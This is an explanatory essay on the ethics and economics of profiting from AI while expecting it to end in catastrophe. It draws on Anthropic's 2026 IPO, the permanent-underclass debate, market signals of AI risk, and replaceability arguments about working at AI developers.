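# Profiting from a Technology You Expect to End in Catastrophe: Is It Defensible?

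## What it means to cash out before a catastrophe

Cash-out reasoning is the inference from "this technology will probably go very badly and I cannot stop it" to "I may, or should, profit from it first". People could reason this way about nuclear weapons or coal, but most of the current debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who build AI think it might end in catastrophe, meaning grave harm to very many people, up to human extinction. The clearest case so far is the stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to potential shareholders, Anthropic warned that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless people developed and deployed it responsibly. NPR's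 *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes this warning and reports an estimate that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion in shares. Employees who were not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

### Who became rich, and when they can sell

The holdings were worth $232 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The shares closed at $126 on 4 December, according to the German investor site aktiencheck.de in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). At that price, the holdings would be worth about $350 billion if nobody had sold any.

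The number of people this made rich is much less certain. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, divided the $232 billion into roughly $44 million per head, but early staff hold far more than recent ones, and Anthropic did not disclose who holds what, so every count is an outside estimate. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated before the listing that 598 non-founder employees would hold at least $100 million each. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested shares before tax. Both figures come from a Reuters story, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), and Reuters could verify neither. After Anthropic set the price, CNN published a fuller breakdown from Hill, which Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* repeats: about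 5,100 employees above $1 million, 2,800 above $10 million and nearly 600 above $100 million. CNBC, which Fore cites, counted at least 400 in the top group. An earlier Hill estimate, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from The Observer, put only about 50 people in that group. Because Hill's own figures for the same group differ twelvefold, it seems wise to use all of these estimates only as a guide to the general scale.

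Part of the gap between Hill and Sacra probably comes from vesting, the point at which shares promised to an employee become the employee's own. Much of the staff's wealth is in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Khaleej Times reported that on 30 September employees and other option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. A person who leaves before her options vest ordinarily loses them. The sums can be very large even for fairly recent arrivals. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, calculated that options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average correspond to about $66 million of stock once vested. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that few people had left Anthropic because they knew what leaving would cost them. An employee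 who concludes that the company is endangering the world therefore has to keep working there to receive the part of her wealth that hasn't vested.

She also has to wait to sell. Most companies bar their staff from selling for three to six months after a listing, under an agreement called a lock-up. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, with 10% released on the first day and up to another 35% after the company publishes its results for fiscal 2026. (Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* puts the second stage after the "first quarterly results", probably the same event, since those will be the company's first results since listing.) An earlier aktiencheck.de article, also headed *Anthropic Aktie*, says a much larger release, of up to 3 billion shares across all holders, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on 17 May 2027, whichever is earlier. The seven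 founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, although Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a provision that lets them transfer up to 29% from about the same date in spring.

After the first two stages, most employees must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, an arrangement under US securities rules in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Anthropic requires many of them to wait 60 days between making the plan and the first sale, so an employee who comes to expect a disaster next month cannot respond by selling before it happens.

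### The argument in four premises

The thought is much older than the listing. In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI, remarked on stage that AI would most likely bring about the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* reported the line, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took it to be at least partly a joke. A joke does not have to supply its premises. An argument does, and this one seems to need four:

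1. Catastrophe is likely.
2. My act hardly changes its probability.
3. The gain is worth having.
4. My taking it wrongs nobody.

Therefore I may take it.

The argument in this form does not obviously need its first premise. If taking the money changes almost nothing, is worth it and wrongs nobody, then a person may take it whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Expecting a catastrophe mostly makes the other premises harder to accept. Savings for old age are worth less to someone who doesn't expect to reach it. It is less reassuring that taking the money hardly changes the probability when the outcome is everyone's death. And people who stand to lose their lives have a stronger complaint than people who stand to lose a little money. The first premise probably persuades people by making restraint look pointless, since turning down the money would leave them poorer without preventing the catastrophe.

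"Likely" also needs care. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10%, according to the website The State of AI. But someone who believes the chance is 10% does not believe that things will probably go badly, and she has an ordinary reason to want money, since she sees a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't happen. Strict cash-out reasoning requires a more pessimistic view than hers, and a more pessimistic one than Anthropic's prospectus, which describes what AI could do. The moral questions about taking part are hardly easier at 10%, though.

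The weak form of the conclusion is that taking the money is permissible, so a person does nothing wrong whether she takes it or declines. The strong form is that she *should* take it, either for her own sake or because morality requires it. The four premises support only the weak conclusion. Taking the money is advisable for her own sake only if it is worth more to her than whatever she gives up for it, which may include her time, her friends' respect or the chance to do something else about the danger. A moral requirement to take it needs a different premise, such as that she would do more good with the money than whoever would otherwise have it. People quite easily move from the weak conclusion to the strong one without defending the extra premise.

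Plenty of people who make money from AI while fearing it do not accept this argument at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the morning of the listing that there is a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and how it will go with an obsession with it. That is a denial of the second premise: on his account Anthropic's participation matters a great deal, and for the better. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, denies it from the other side. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If either is right, the comfortable idea that it makes no difference who takes part is false, at least for the company as a whole. (One employee among 5,300 is a different matter.)

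Researchers' motives are also more mixed than the argument implies. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a conversation with Sun, lists what Sun found: real optimism, a belief that the technology is inevitable, a hope of building a worthy successor to humanity, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". Only the last comes close to cashing out. However, outsiders can't check off-the-record interviews, and people don't always report their own motives reliably, especially when this much money is involved.

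### Four ways of making the money

The most direct way to profit is to work for a developer for pay and shares, but the jobs vary widely. According to Khaleej Times, Anthropic advertised in 2024 for an administrator to manage its leaders' calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity. That person and the engineer who trains the models both profit through their labour, but it would be strange to say they contribute equally to the danger.

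A person can instead buy and hold shares, doing no work for the company and gaining if the price rises. But an investor does not have to keep that gain. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press story on KSL.

To sell out at a high price, a person must own shares, guess when to sell, and find a buyer, who takes on the risk that the price falls. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged a sale in which staff and other shareholders sold about $4.66 billion worth of shares at $25.91 each, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported. Eight months later the price was nearly five times as high.

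The remaining way is to bet that the price will fall. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less, return it, and keep the difference. If the price rises instead, she loses money, and there is no limit to how much. A person who shorted Anthropic at $73.85, its low of 25 November, would have paid $126 to close the bet on 4 December, losing $52 a share. Put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, limit the loss to what the buyer paid for them, but she earns nothing if the price falls only after they expire.

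Such bets pay out on a market crash, a steep fall in asset prices, which is not the same as a catastrophe. Anthropic's shares fell 36% from their first-day high of $115.10 to that low of $73.85, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, without any catastrophe. Early in the slide, Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that investors were worried about insiders selling and a bubble in AI stocks. Then the shares rose almost 16% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety. There was other good news that day, including the company's entry into the large MSCI share indices, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. But it does suggest that share prices are a poor gauge of danger. They follow expected profits, so danger affects them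 only as far as buyers think it will affect those profits.

Which trade makes sense depends on whether an investor expects a crash or a catastrophe. Someone who expects a crash but no catastrophe is an ordinary sceptic about valuations, and the argument above does not apply to her. If she instead expects a catastrophe with no crash beforehand, she has a reason to hold shares, or to sell only when she wants to spend the money. Shorting would be a mistake, because in the worst case there would be no market left to pay her.

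The four ways also differ in how much a person causes the danger and how much she only benefits from it. Someone who trains the models plainly helps cause it. A saver whose pension fund tracks an MSCI index now owns a little of Anthropic without having chosen to, and she contributes to the danger only weakly and indirectly, if at all. Buyers in the offering itself fall between the two, since they gave the company new capital. The short seller does nothing to help the company but gains from other people's losses.

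### Consequences, duties and a crumbling dyke

Moral theories disagree about which of these differences matter, and a small example makes the disagreement easier to see. A hundred households live behind an earth dyke. A builder pays anyone $50 for each cartload of gravel they dig out of the dyke. Each load raises the chance that the dyke fails by 1 in 10,000, and a flood would cost each household $20,000, or $2 million for the village. Each load therefore does $200 of expected damage ($2,000,000 ÷ 10,000), or $2 per household.

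Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are, and it usually counts everybody's interests equally. A consequentialist villager looks at her marginal effect, the difference between what happens if she digs and what happens if she does not. That difference depends heavily on what her neighbour would do. If her load would otherwise stay in the dyke, digging earns $50 and does $200 of expected damage, so it is wrong, even though a 1 in 10,000 chance feels negligible. If a neighbour would dig out the same load an hour later (call this replacement), the damage happens either way and her choice affects only who gets the $50. Then she may dig, and she may even be obliged to if she would spend the money on sandbags and he would not.

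Deontology holds that some acts are wrong, and some duties binding, whatever the overall results. A deontologist can object that the villager is selling other people's protection, which isn't hers to sell even if her neighbour would do the same. She would then be complicit in the flood, meaning that she is responsible for a wrong because she took part in it, even if her part made no difference. But deontology can also be more lenient than a theory that considers only results. Many deontologists accept a personal prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial sum would. Most also think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it or merely profiting from it. On most such views, a villager who leaves the dyke alone and sells her spare boat to worried neighbours at a high price is less blameworthy than the one with the cart.

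A collective action problem is a pattern of incentives in which each person gains from an act that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. Identifying the pattern does not settle whether the act is wrong under either theory. Suppose that each of a hundred households can dig one load from the dyke, and nobody digs in place of those who refrain. Digging earns a household $50 and adds $2 to its own expected damage, leaving it $48 better off whatever the others do. If all hundred dig, each earns $50 but bears 100 × $2 = $200 of expected damage, leaving it $150 worse off than if nobody had dug. Each villager could truthfully say that her load hardly changed the probability of a flood, even though together the loads raised it by about one percentage point.

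The premises of cash-out reasoning can be challenged separately. One is that the gain is worth having, which depends on what money can still buy for someone who expects a catastrophe, and how soon she expects it. Another is that one person's act hardly changes the probability of catastrophe. This depends on whether someone else would otherwise do the work, if the act is taking a job, or on how the purchase affects the company's cost of capital (the return that investors demand for funding it), if the act is buying shares. As in the village, this premise may hold for each person and fail for all of them together. Objections that do not depend on consequences bear on the claim that taking the money wrongs nobody, as do the complaints of particular people, such as the buyer of an insider's shares, or a public that wants to hear what insiders know (Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit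 in September over safety and has spoken against the company since). Whether the gains can reduce the harm matters most for the strong conclusion, and the question has some practical weight because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A person can reject the argument without taking a side on whether catastrophe is likely.

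## Whether the money would be worth having

People in Silicon Valley hold opposite views about what money will be worth once AI can do most work. Sheridan Clayborne, who works at AI start-ups, told the San Francisco Standard that this is "the last chance to build generational wealth". Elon Musk said of retirement savings, "It won't matter." A Wall Street Journal column on To Vima repeats both remarks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, never gave the widely quoted warning that 2025 to 2030 may be ordinary people's last chance to get rich, which the column traces to social media posts.

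### The case for getting rich now

Clayborne's worry, usually called the "permanent underclass", is that AI will end wages and anyone who has no wealth by then will never be able to acquire any. Rudolf Laine wrote one of the essays behind the idea, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarises and then disputes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. The argument is that once AI does all the work, including founding and running companies, nobody can rise by working. Everyone gets about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone's savings grow at about the same rate, and a person who starts with a thousand times her neighbour's wealth still has a thousand times as much later. Governments also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because a strong economy no longer needs an educated and fairly contented workforce.

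Money might also buy more than it does today, when even the very rich struggle to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. If the best engineer is an AI model that anyone can copy for the price of the computing power, a rich person no longer has to find and persuade the right people.

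The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), and explain why the rich might extend their lead. So far, labour and capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets) have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers earn more. If robots could do all the work without people, their owners could keep adding robots without the returns collapsing. The share of national income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20% to 40% in developed countries, would then rise towards 100%.

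Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of public shares. They suggest that with full automation the coefficient for income might settle around 0.95, even if everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no losses. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future to start accumulating wealth early, invest in private AI companies and take unusually large risks, but they warn that someone who does this will probably go bust.

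They offer this advice only to people who care about their place in the distribution rather than how much they can buy. I think this is the most important qualification in the essay. In Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer, more static Norway, where everybody lives well but nobody can move up in rank. Money there buys rank, and a person might reasonably want that, or some say in how the world is run. But when fear makes people take jobs they would otherwise refuse, it is usually fear of destitution.

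### How many futures reward having it

Alexander thinks that very few futures reward present wealth. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes these futures as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of abundance. He jokes that even there, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. His serious point is that if a few people own galaxies, a little charity would make everyone else rich by today's standards.

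Alexander's earlier essay gives eight reasons to doubt Laine's prediction:

- AI may kill everyone.
- Benevolent AI systems may level out wealth. He is not optimistic, since companies and governments would each rather have systems that obey them.
- Voters may tax large fortunes faster than they grow, which he finds quite likely.
- Rich people may divide their fortunes among very many children. He doubts that this will matter much, because some won't.
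- People may settle other planets, where they would rarely meet anyone much richer or poorer than themselves.
- Inequality may take other forms. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, which would matter more in her daily life than a trillionaire she never meets.
- Goods may become so plentiful that only prestige items are worth buying.
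- People may move into virtual worlds, where anyone can be the richest person around.

Alexander lists eight ways the prediction could fail, but they don't show that the shoreline is tiny, because he attaches no numbers to them and several leave enormous inequality in place. Still, the savings example somewhat weakens the case for getting rich now. In an economy that grows that fast, a small sum would be enough to live on, and people could have that much without having joined an AI company.

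Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They worry, though, that capital would move to low-tax countries unless governments coordinated. Savings would therefore keep a person from destitution only if democratic redistribution failed while property rights survived.

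*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that this combination is unstable. Today a state that seizes property frightens the people who create wealth. If AI creates the wealth, a government can take over a company and the machines will keep working for the new owner. The shareholders would contribute nothing to production or defence, and in a war they might get in the way. Eventually the human officials would go too, because they would be the slowest part of the government. The argument depends on the rich having little political power, which many people will doubt, since plenty of governments have neglected the poor for centuries while protecting the rich. Even so, if the state stopped depending on its people, private wealth would become less secure as well as more necessary.

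Critics of the rush for money sometimes compare today's rich with the senators of the western Roman Empire. Over several centuries, senatorial families bought out small farmers, and many free citizens became a permanent underclass of tenants whom the law bound to the land. But the senators relied on soldiers from outside their class to protect their position, and by the eighth century new military and church elites had displaced or absorbed them almost everywhere. In the comparison, AI systems, or whoever commands them, correspond to the soldiers. Being rich could also be dangerous when power changed hands. When the general Sulla seized Rome in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and confiscated their estates.

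I think the analogy is weaker than it first looks. The senators' decline took centuries, and many generations of them lived and died rich, so a parent who wants security for her own children might look at the same history and envy them. She should also compare them with the tenants, who lived through the same invasions without villas. In Gaul many senatorial families kept land and became bishops, and their money and education presumably helped. As for Sulla's lists, his ally Crassus built much of his fortune by buying the confiscated estates cheaply, so wealth was dangerous mainly to people on the losing side. The analogy does better if AI compresses those centuries into a few years, since then nobody gets the comfortable generations in between. It establishes that owners can lose everything to the people who guard it, and a person should give that possibility some weight, but it does not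 make wealth useless. (Some critics also call it monstrous to help bring such a world about for money. That charge would stand even if the money were perfectly safe.)

### An example with four futures

The disagreement's effect on a decision is easier to see with some invented numbers. A woman can earn an extra $5 million by working for five years at an AI company. The money is worth 100 points to her if AI then ends wages and private wealth stays secure, 2 points if everyone is already rich, and nothing if everyone is dead or the state has seized it.

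| Future | Probability | Benefit of having the money | Probability × benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Seizure of wealth | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Secure private wealth | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Broad abundance | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100% | | 11 |

About 91% of the expected benefit comes from secure private wealth, a future to which she gives a one in ten chance. Suppose giving up five years is a loss of 8 points, including whatever else she might have done with the time. The job is then worth taking, because its expected benefit is 11 points. But if she moves five percentage points of probability from secure private wealth to broad abundance, the benefit falls to 6.1 points and the job is no longer worth taking. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within five points, so she can probably justify whichever answer she wanted at the start.

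The total also falls if she is more pessimistic. If she raises the chance of extinction to 70% and lowers the chances of the other three futures in proportion, the chance of secure private wealth is 3.75% and the total is about 4.1. Strict cash-out reasoning starts from the belief that catastrophe is likely, but in this example that belief removes most of the reason to want the money.

The table leaves out whatever the money buys before AI arrives. If that is worth another 6 points, the pessimist's total rises to 10.1 and the job is again worth taking. But then most of the benefit is a few comfortable years, which she can have only if the company pays her before AI arrives.

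The estimated loss of 8 points might also be too low. Alexander argues that if these are the last years in which anyone can get rich, they are also the last in which anyone can change the world. He reasons that anyone who could change it later could still get rich by finding somebody to pay her to do so or to refrain. He would rather people spent the time on art, donations, discoveries or public argument. His proof is weak, because people often change the world without being able to charge for it. His own example, St Veronica, is remembered for giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, and nobody paid her. But he is right more generally that five years is a lot to give up if those years turn out to matter unusually much.

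### Betting on the end of the world

A person who expects a catastrophe might try to profit from her forecast without working for anyone, but a direct bet on extinction would fail. If she staked $100 on it and won, nobody would be left to pay her, and she wouldn't be alive to collect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) makes the same point about asset prices. Investors value an asset by its possible payouts, weighting each by how much they would value money in that situation. Human investors presumably give no weight to payouts after human extinction, so a promise to pay a trillion dollars then would add nothing to an asset's price today.

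A bet on catastrophe works better if the pessimist is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky thought humanity had a 50% chance of surviving until 2030, his expected repayment would be $100, so the loan would cost him nothing on average.

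This works for $100 between people who trust each other. For $100,000, the lender would want some assurance that the borrower will have the money in 2030. If she sets aside enough to repay him, she defeats the only point of borrowing, which was to spend the money before the end of the world. If she does spend it, he has to hope she can earn it back. They could agree to give her an extra year to do so, but that helps only if people can still earn wages by then.

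The economist Tyler Cowen thinks pessimists have a better trade available. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests they keep most of their money in ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far "out of the money", which pay only if prices fall a long way. He argues that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the owner could cash in well before everyone dies. He suspects that people who won't buy the puts don't really expect things to be that bad. When Cowen (2023) had earlier asked pessimists whether they had changed their investments to match their beliefs, they almost always said no.

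Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will probably boost the economy enormously and might kill everyone. Shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish advice, such as buying Nvidia shares or getting a job at Anthropic. Some recommend call options, which pay if prices rise a long way. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it might kill everyone, but only the first belief matters much for choosing investments. An investor who disagreed with them would say that AI is a bubble.

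Cowen is right that a few puts are compatible with expecting a boom. Whether they are a good purchase is another question. Suppose that $10,000 of puts would pay $200,000 in a crash, and that the market puts the chance of a crash at 5% a year, so that the price is fair. A pessimist who thinks AI raises the chance to 5.5% expects $11,000 back on average, a gain of $1,000. Sellers of crash insurance usually charge more than the fair price, which could easily wipe that out. (As with any insurance, she might still buy it, if she would need the money unusually badly in a crash.)

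The trade makes sense only for an investor who thinks catastrophe is likely, expects a market crash to come first, thinks other investors underrate that crash, and will have time to spend the winnings. Someone who expects prices to rise until the day an AI system kills everyone has no use for puts, so her decision not to buy them is little evidence that she is insincere. I think Cowen's challenge does have force against pessimists who predict years of visible, worsening disasters.

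A pessimist who wants to bet would probably do better with bets that pay when she survives. If she thinks a treaty limiting AI would greatly improve humanity's chances, she could bet that it will pass. She would then win money in a world where she is more likely to live long enough to use it, so she can accept slightly worse odds than other people would. But a very successful treaty might lead to broad abundance, where the winnings would matter little.

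### What interest rates suggest

If many investors expected extinction or sudden riches, lending ought to look different. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both expectations give people less reason to save. Someone who expects to be dead has no use for savings, and someone who expects to be far richer would rather spend more now. With fewer people willing to lend, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. The simplest version of the model is roughly:

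real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (*k* × growth in consumption)

Here *k* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and a value of 2 is common. With impatience at 1% and growth at 1%, the real rate is 3%. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5%, but so does raising growth to 2% with no chance of extinction. A high rate could therefore be a sign that investors expect something drastic, but not of whether they expect it to be good or bad. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because a higher risk of extinction would lower them, while faster growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount those profits.

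Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. They observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. A pessimist who accepts the second explanation can take out a cheap long-term loan, spend the money, and repay it only if she is wrong. This is much like the bet with Caplan, except that a bank will want collateral.

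Belief in the permanent underclass should also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households who know that their wealth when transformative AI is invented will decide how much AI labour they control. Their competition to accumulate wealth beforehand raises interest rates in the model to between 10% and 16%, from about 3% without it. Actual rates are far lower, which suggests that few investors hold this belief or that few are acting on it.

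The inference from rates has several weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brought goods nobody can buy yet, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save *more* to afford them, and rates would fall.

Changes in interest rates since the forum post are also hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simple model, this would imply that the average release, counting both good and bad news,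 made investors expect about 0.05 percentage points less growth a year, or made them think an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) about 0.1 percentage points less likely each year. Either would be an odd response to a better AI model. But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, for instance that the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe bonds. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but leave open what investors expect from it.

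Long-term yields have risen more recently. A Reuters columnist suggests that bond markets may at last be reacting to AI companies' spending plans, although oil-driven inflation has contributed. Heavy borrowing to build data centres would raise rates even if no investor had thought about extinction, so the higher rates don't show that investors fear it. Because the low rates of 2023 no longer describe the market, they also give little guidance to a person deciding what to do with her savings.

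### Spending early, and keeping something back

Musk's remark about retirement points to a simpler response, which is to save less and spend sooner. This differs from profiting, since a schoolteacher can stop paying into her pension without making any money from AI. The adjustment is also fairly small for most beliefs about the risk. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before she retires, a dollar of retirement saving is worth about 90% as much as she had assumed. At 80%, it is worth a fifth as much as she had assumed. She then has good reason to save much less, though perhaps not to stop, because being old with no money would be very bad.

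A common reply is that people should plan for the futures in which their plans matter. If there is a 95% chance that everyone dies, they should prepare for the other 5%, in which a pension would be useful. This is good advice for choosing between two pensions, but it doesn't settle how much to put into one, because a holiday next summer is worth having in nearly all of the futures and a pension in only a few.

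Employees of AI companies would find it hard to spend their money early, because so much of their pay arrives late. An employee who expects a catastrophe within two years should discount her unvested shares almost as heavily as her pension. If she has stopped saving for old age because of AI but stays in the job for shares that vest in 2029, she is basing the two decisions on different forecasts.

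The strongest reason to want the money may be the chance of a partial catastrophe, one that leaves most people alive and most markets working. Examples include an epidemic engineered with the help of AI, months of power cuts, and mass unemployment that governments handle badly. This reason doesn't depend on predicting who will own resources in space. Money would let a family move house, pay for medical care, store supplies and go without wages for a while.

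Protecting a family against a partial catastrophe also takes a fairly limited amount of money. Ignoring interest and inflation, a family that spends $80,000 a year could live for five years on $400,000 and for fifty on $4 million. Another $40 million would add five hundred years, which is more than any partial catastrophe would require. The richest Anthropic employees, if they have been able to sell some of their shares, may already have all the protection that money can give their families. If so, they would need some other reason to stay for the rest of the money.

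A family that wants protection should also hold its wealth differently from one that wants rank. Trammell and Patel's advice to take large risks on private AI companies suits someone who would rather go bust than be average, but it is poor advice for a parent, who needs the money most if AI goes wrong, when shares in an AI company might be worth very little. Alexander favours index funds for someone who accepts Laine's argument.

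## Whether working for the developers makes the danger worse

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This is the replacement defence, the usual support for the premise that one person's act hardly changes the probability of catastrophe. If the company would fill the job anyway, a worker who turns it down gives up the pay without changing the danger.

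Geoffrey Hinton has excused his work on AI by saying that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The excuse is weak in his case, because he worked on neural networks for decades, through long periods when most AI researchers had given up on them. Somebody else would probably have made his discoveries, but perhaps years later, and the excuse ignores that delay. It is a better excuse for an engineer who joins a company of 5,000 people today.

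### The chemical weapons scientist

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. This excuse covers far too much, since someone else would also have taken the job of supervising a gas chamber at Belsen. Still, Glover thinks people who judge acts by their results will find the excuse hard to refute.

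The answer to "what if everyone did that?" depends on how one describes the act, so the question doesn't refute the scientist's claim that taking the job leaves the amount of weapons research unchanged. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons. But if biologists took such jobs only where an equally good biologist would otherwise have done so, the amount of research would stay the same.

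Glover has more hope for side effects. A scientist who cares about doing good will probably find something more useful to do with his freedom than the other applicants would with theirs. If he refuses on principle, he may make the research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead takes the job and works as slowly as his employer will tolerate, the constant pretence may damage his honesty in the rest of his life. (Bernard Williams's chemist George faces a similar choice, but Williams's objection concerns integrity more than results.)

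Side effects can also favour taking the job. The scientist may have a large family, no other prospects, and so little standing that nobody would notice his refusal. Most people have similarly little standing. Hinton's departure made news around the world, but a junior engineer's would probably interest only her team. Still, small effects sometimes grow by prompting more of the same, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Resignations might spread in a similar way, though it is very hard to tell beforehand whether a particular one will lead to others.

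### What the next hire would have done

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) compares what a worker would achieve in a job with what her replacement would achieve, starting with a job that does good. In his example, Sophie would save ten lives a week at a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine, so her taking the job saves one additional life a week.

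MacAskill then does the same subtraction for harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, whose emissions harm everybody a little. Someone else would have taken the job and would probably have cared less about the climate. As long as she causes no more emissions than that person would have, nobody is worse off because she took it. MacAskill uses this argument to defend taking such jobs in order to donate the salary, and he excludes careers such as contract killing. But the subtraction also applies to someone who keeps the money.

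A good engineer will find it hard to meet the condition that she do no more harm than her replacement would. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler met the condition by deliberately running his factories less efficiently than someone else would have. An AI company usually hires a researcher because it expects her to improve its models more than the next candidate would. If more capable models are more dangerous, her greater skill also makes her do more harm than that candidate would.

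Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement, because the replacement usually leaves another job empty, which starts a chain of replacements. Suppose Anna would add 100 units of danger at an AI company. If she becomes a teacher instead, the company hires Boris, who adds 90. But Boris leaves a rival developer, where he was adding 60, and the rival replaces him with Carla, a new graduate, who adds 50. The total is 160 units if Anna takes the job (100 + 60) and 140 if she refuses (90 + 50). Her effect is therefore 20 units, twice the 10 units given by the simple comparison.

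The chain can also make refusal harmful. Boris might have come from a group that tests AI models for dangers, where he was removing 30 units and nobody would replace him. The total would then be 70 if Anna takes the job and 90 if she refuses. Anna will rarely know which chain she is in.

MacAskill and Todd helped to found the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which in its early days used the simple comparison as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Its article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) withdrew that defence and apologised for not clarifying the charity's views sooner. The main problem was that replacement shows that a worker's effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half of a great harm is a great harm. Sometimes an employer can't find anybody else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better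 than the second best.

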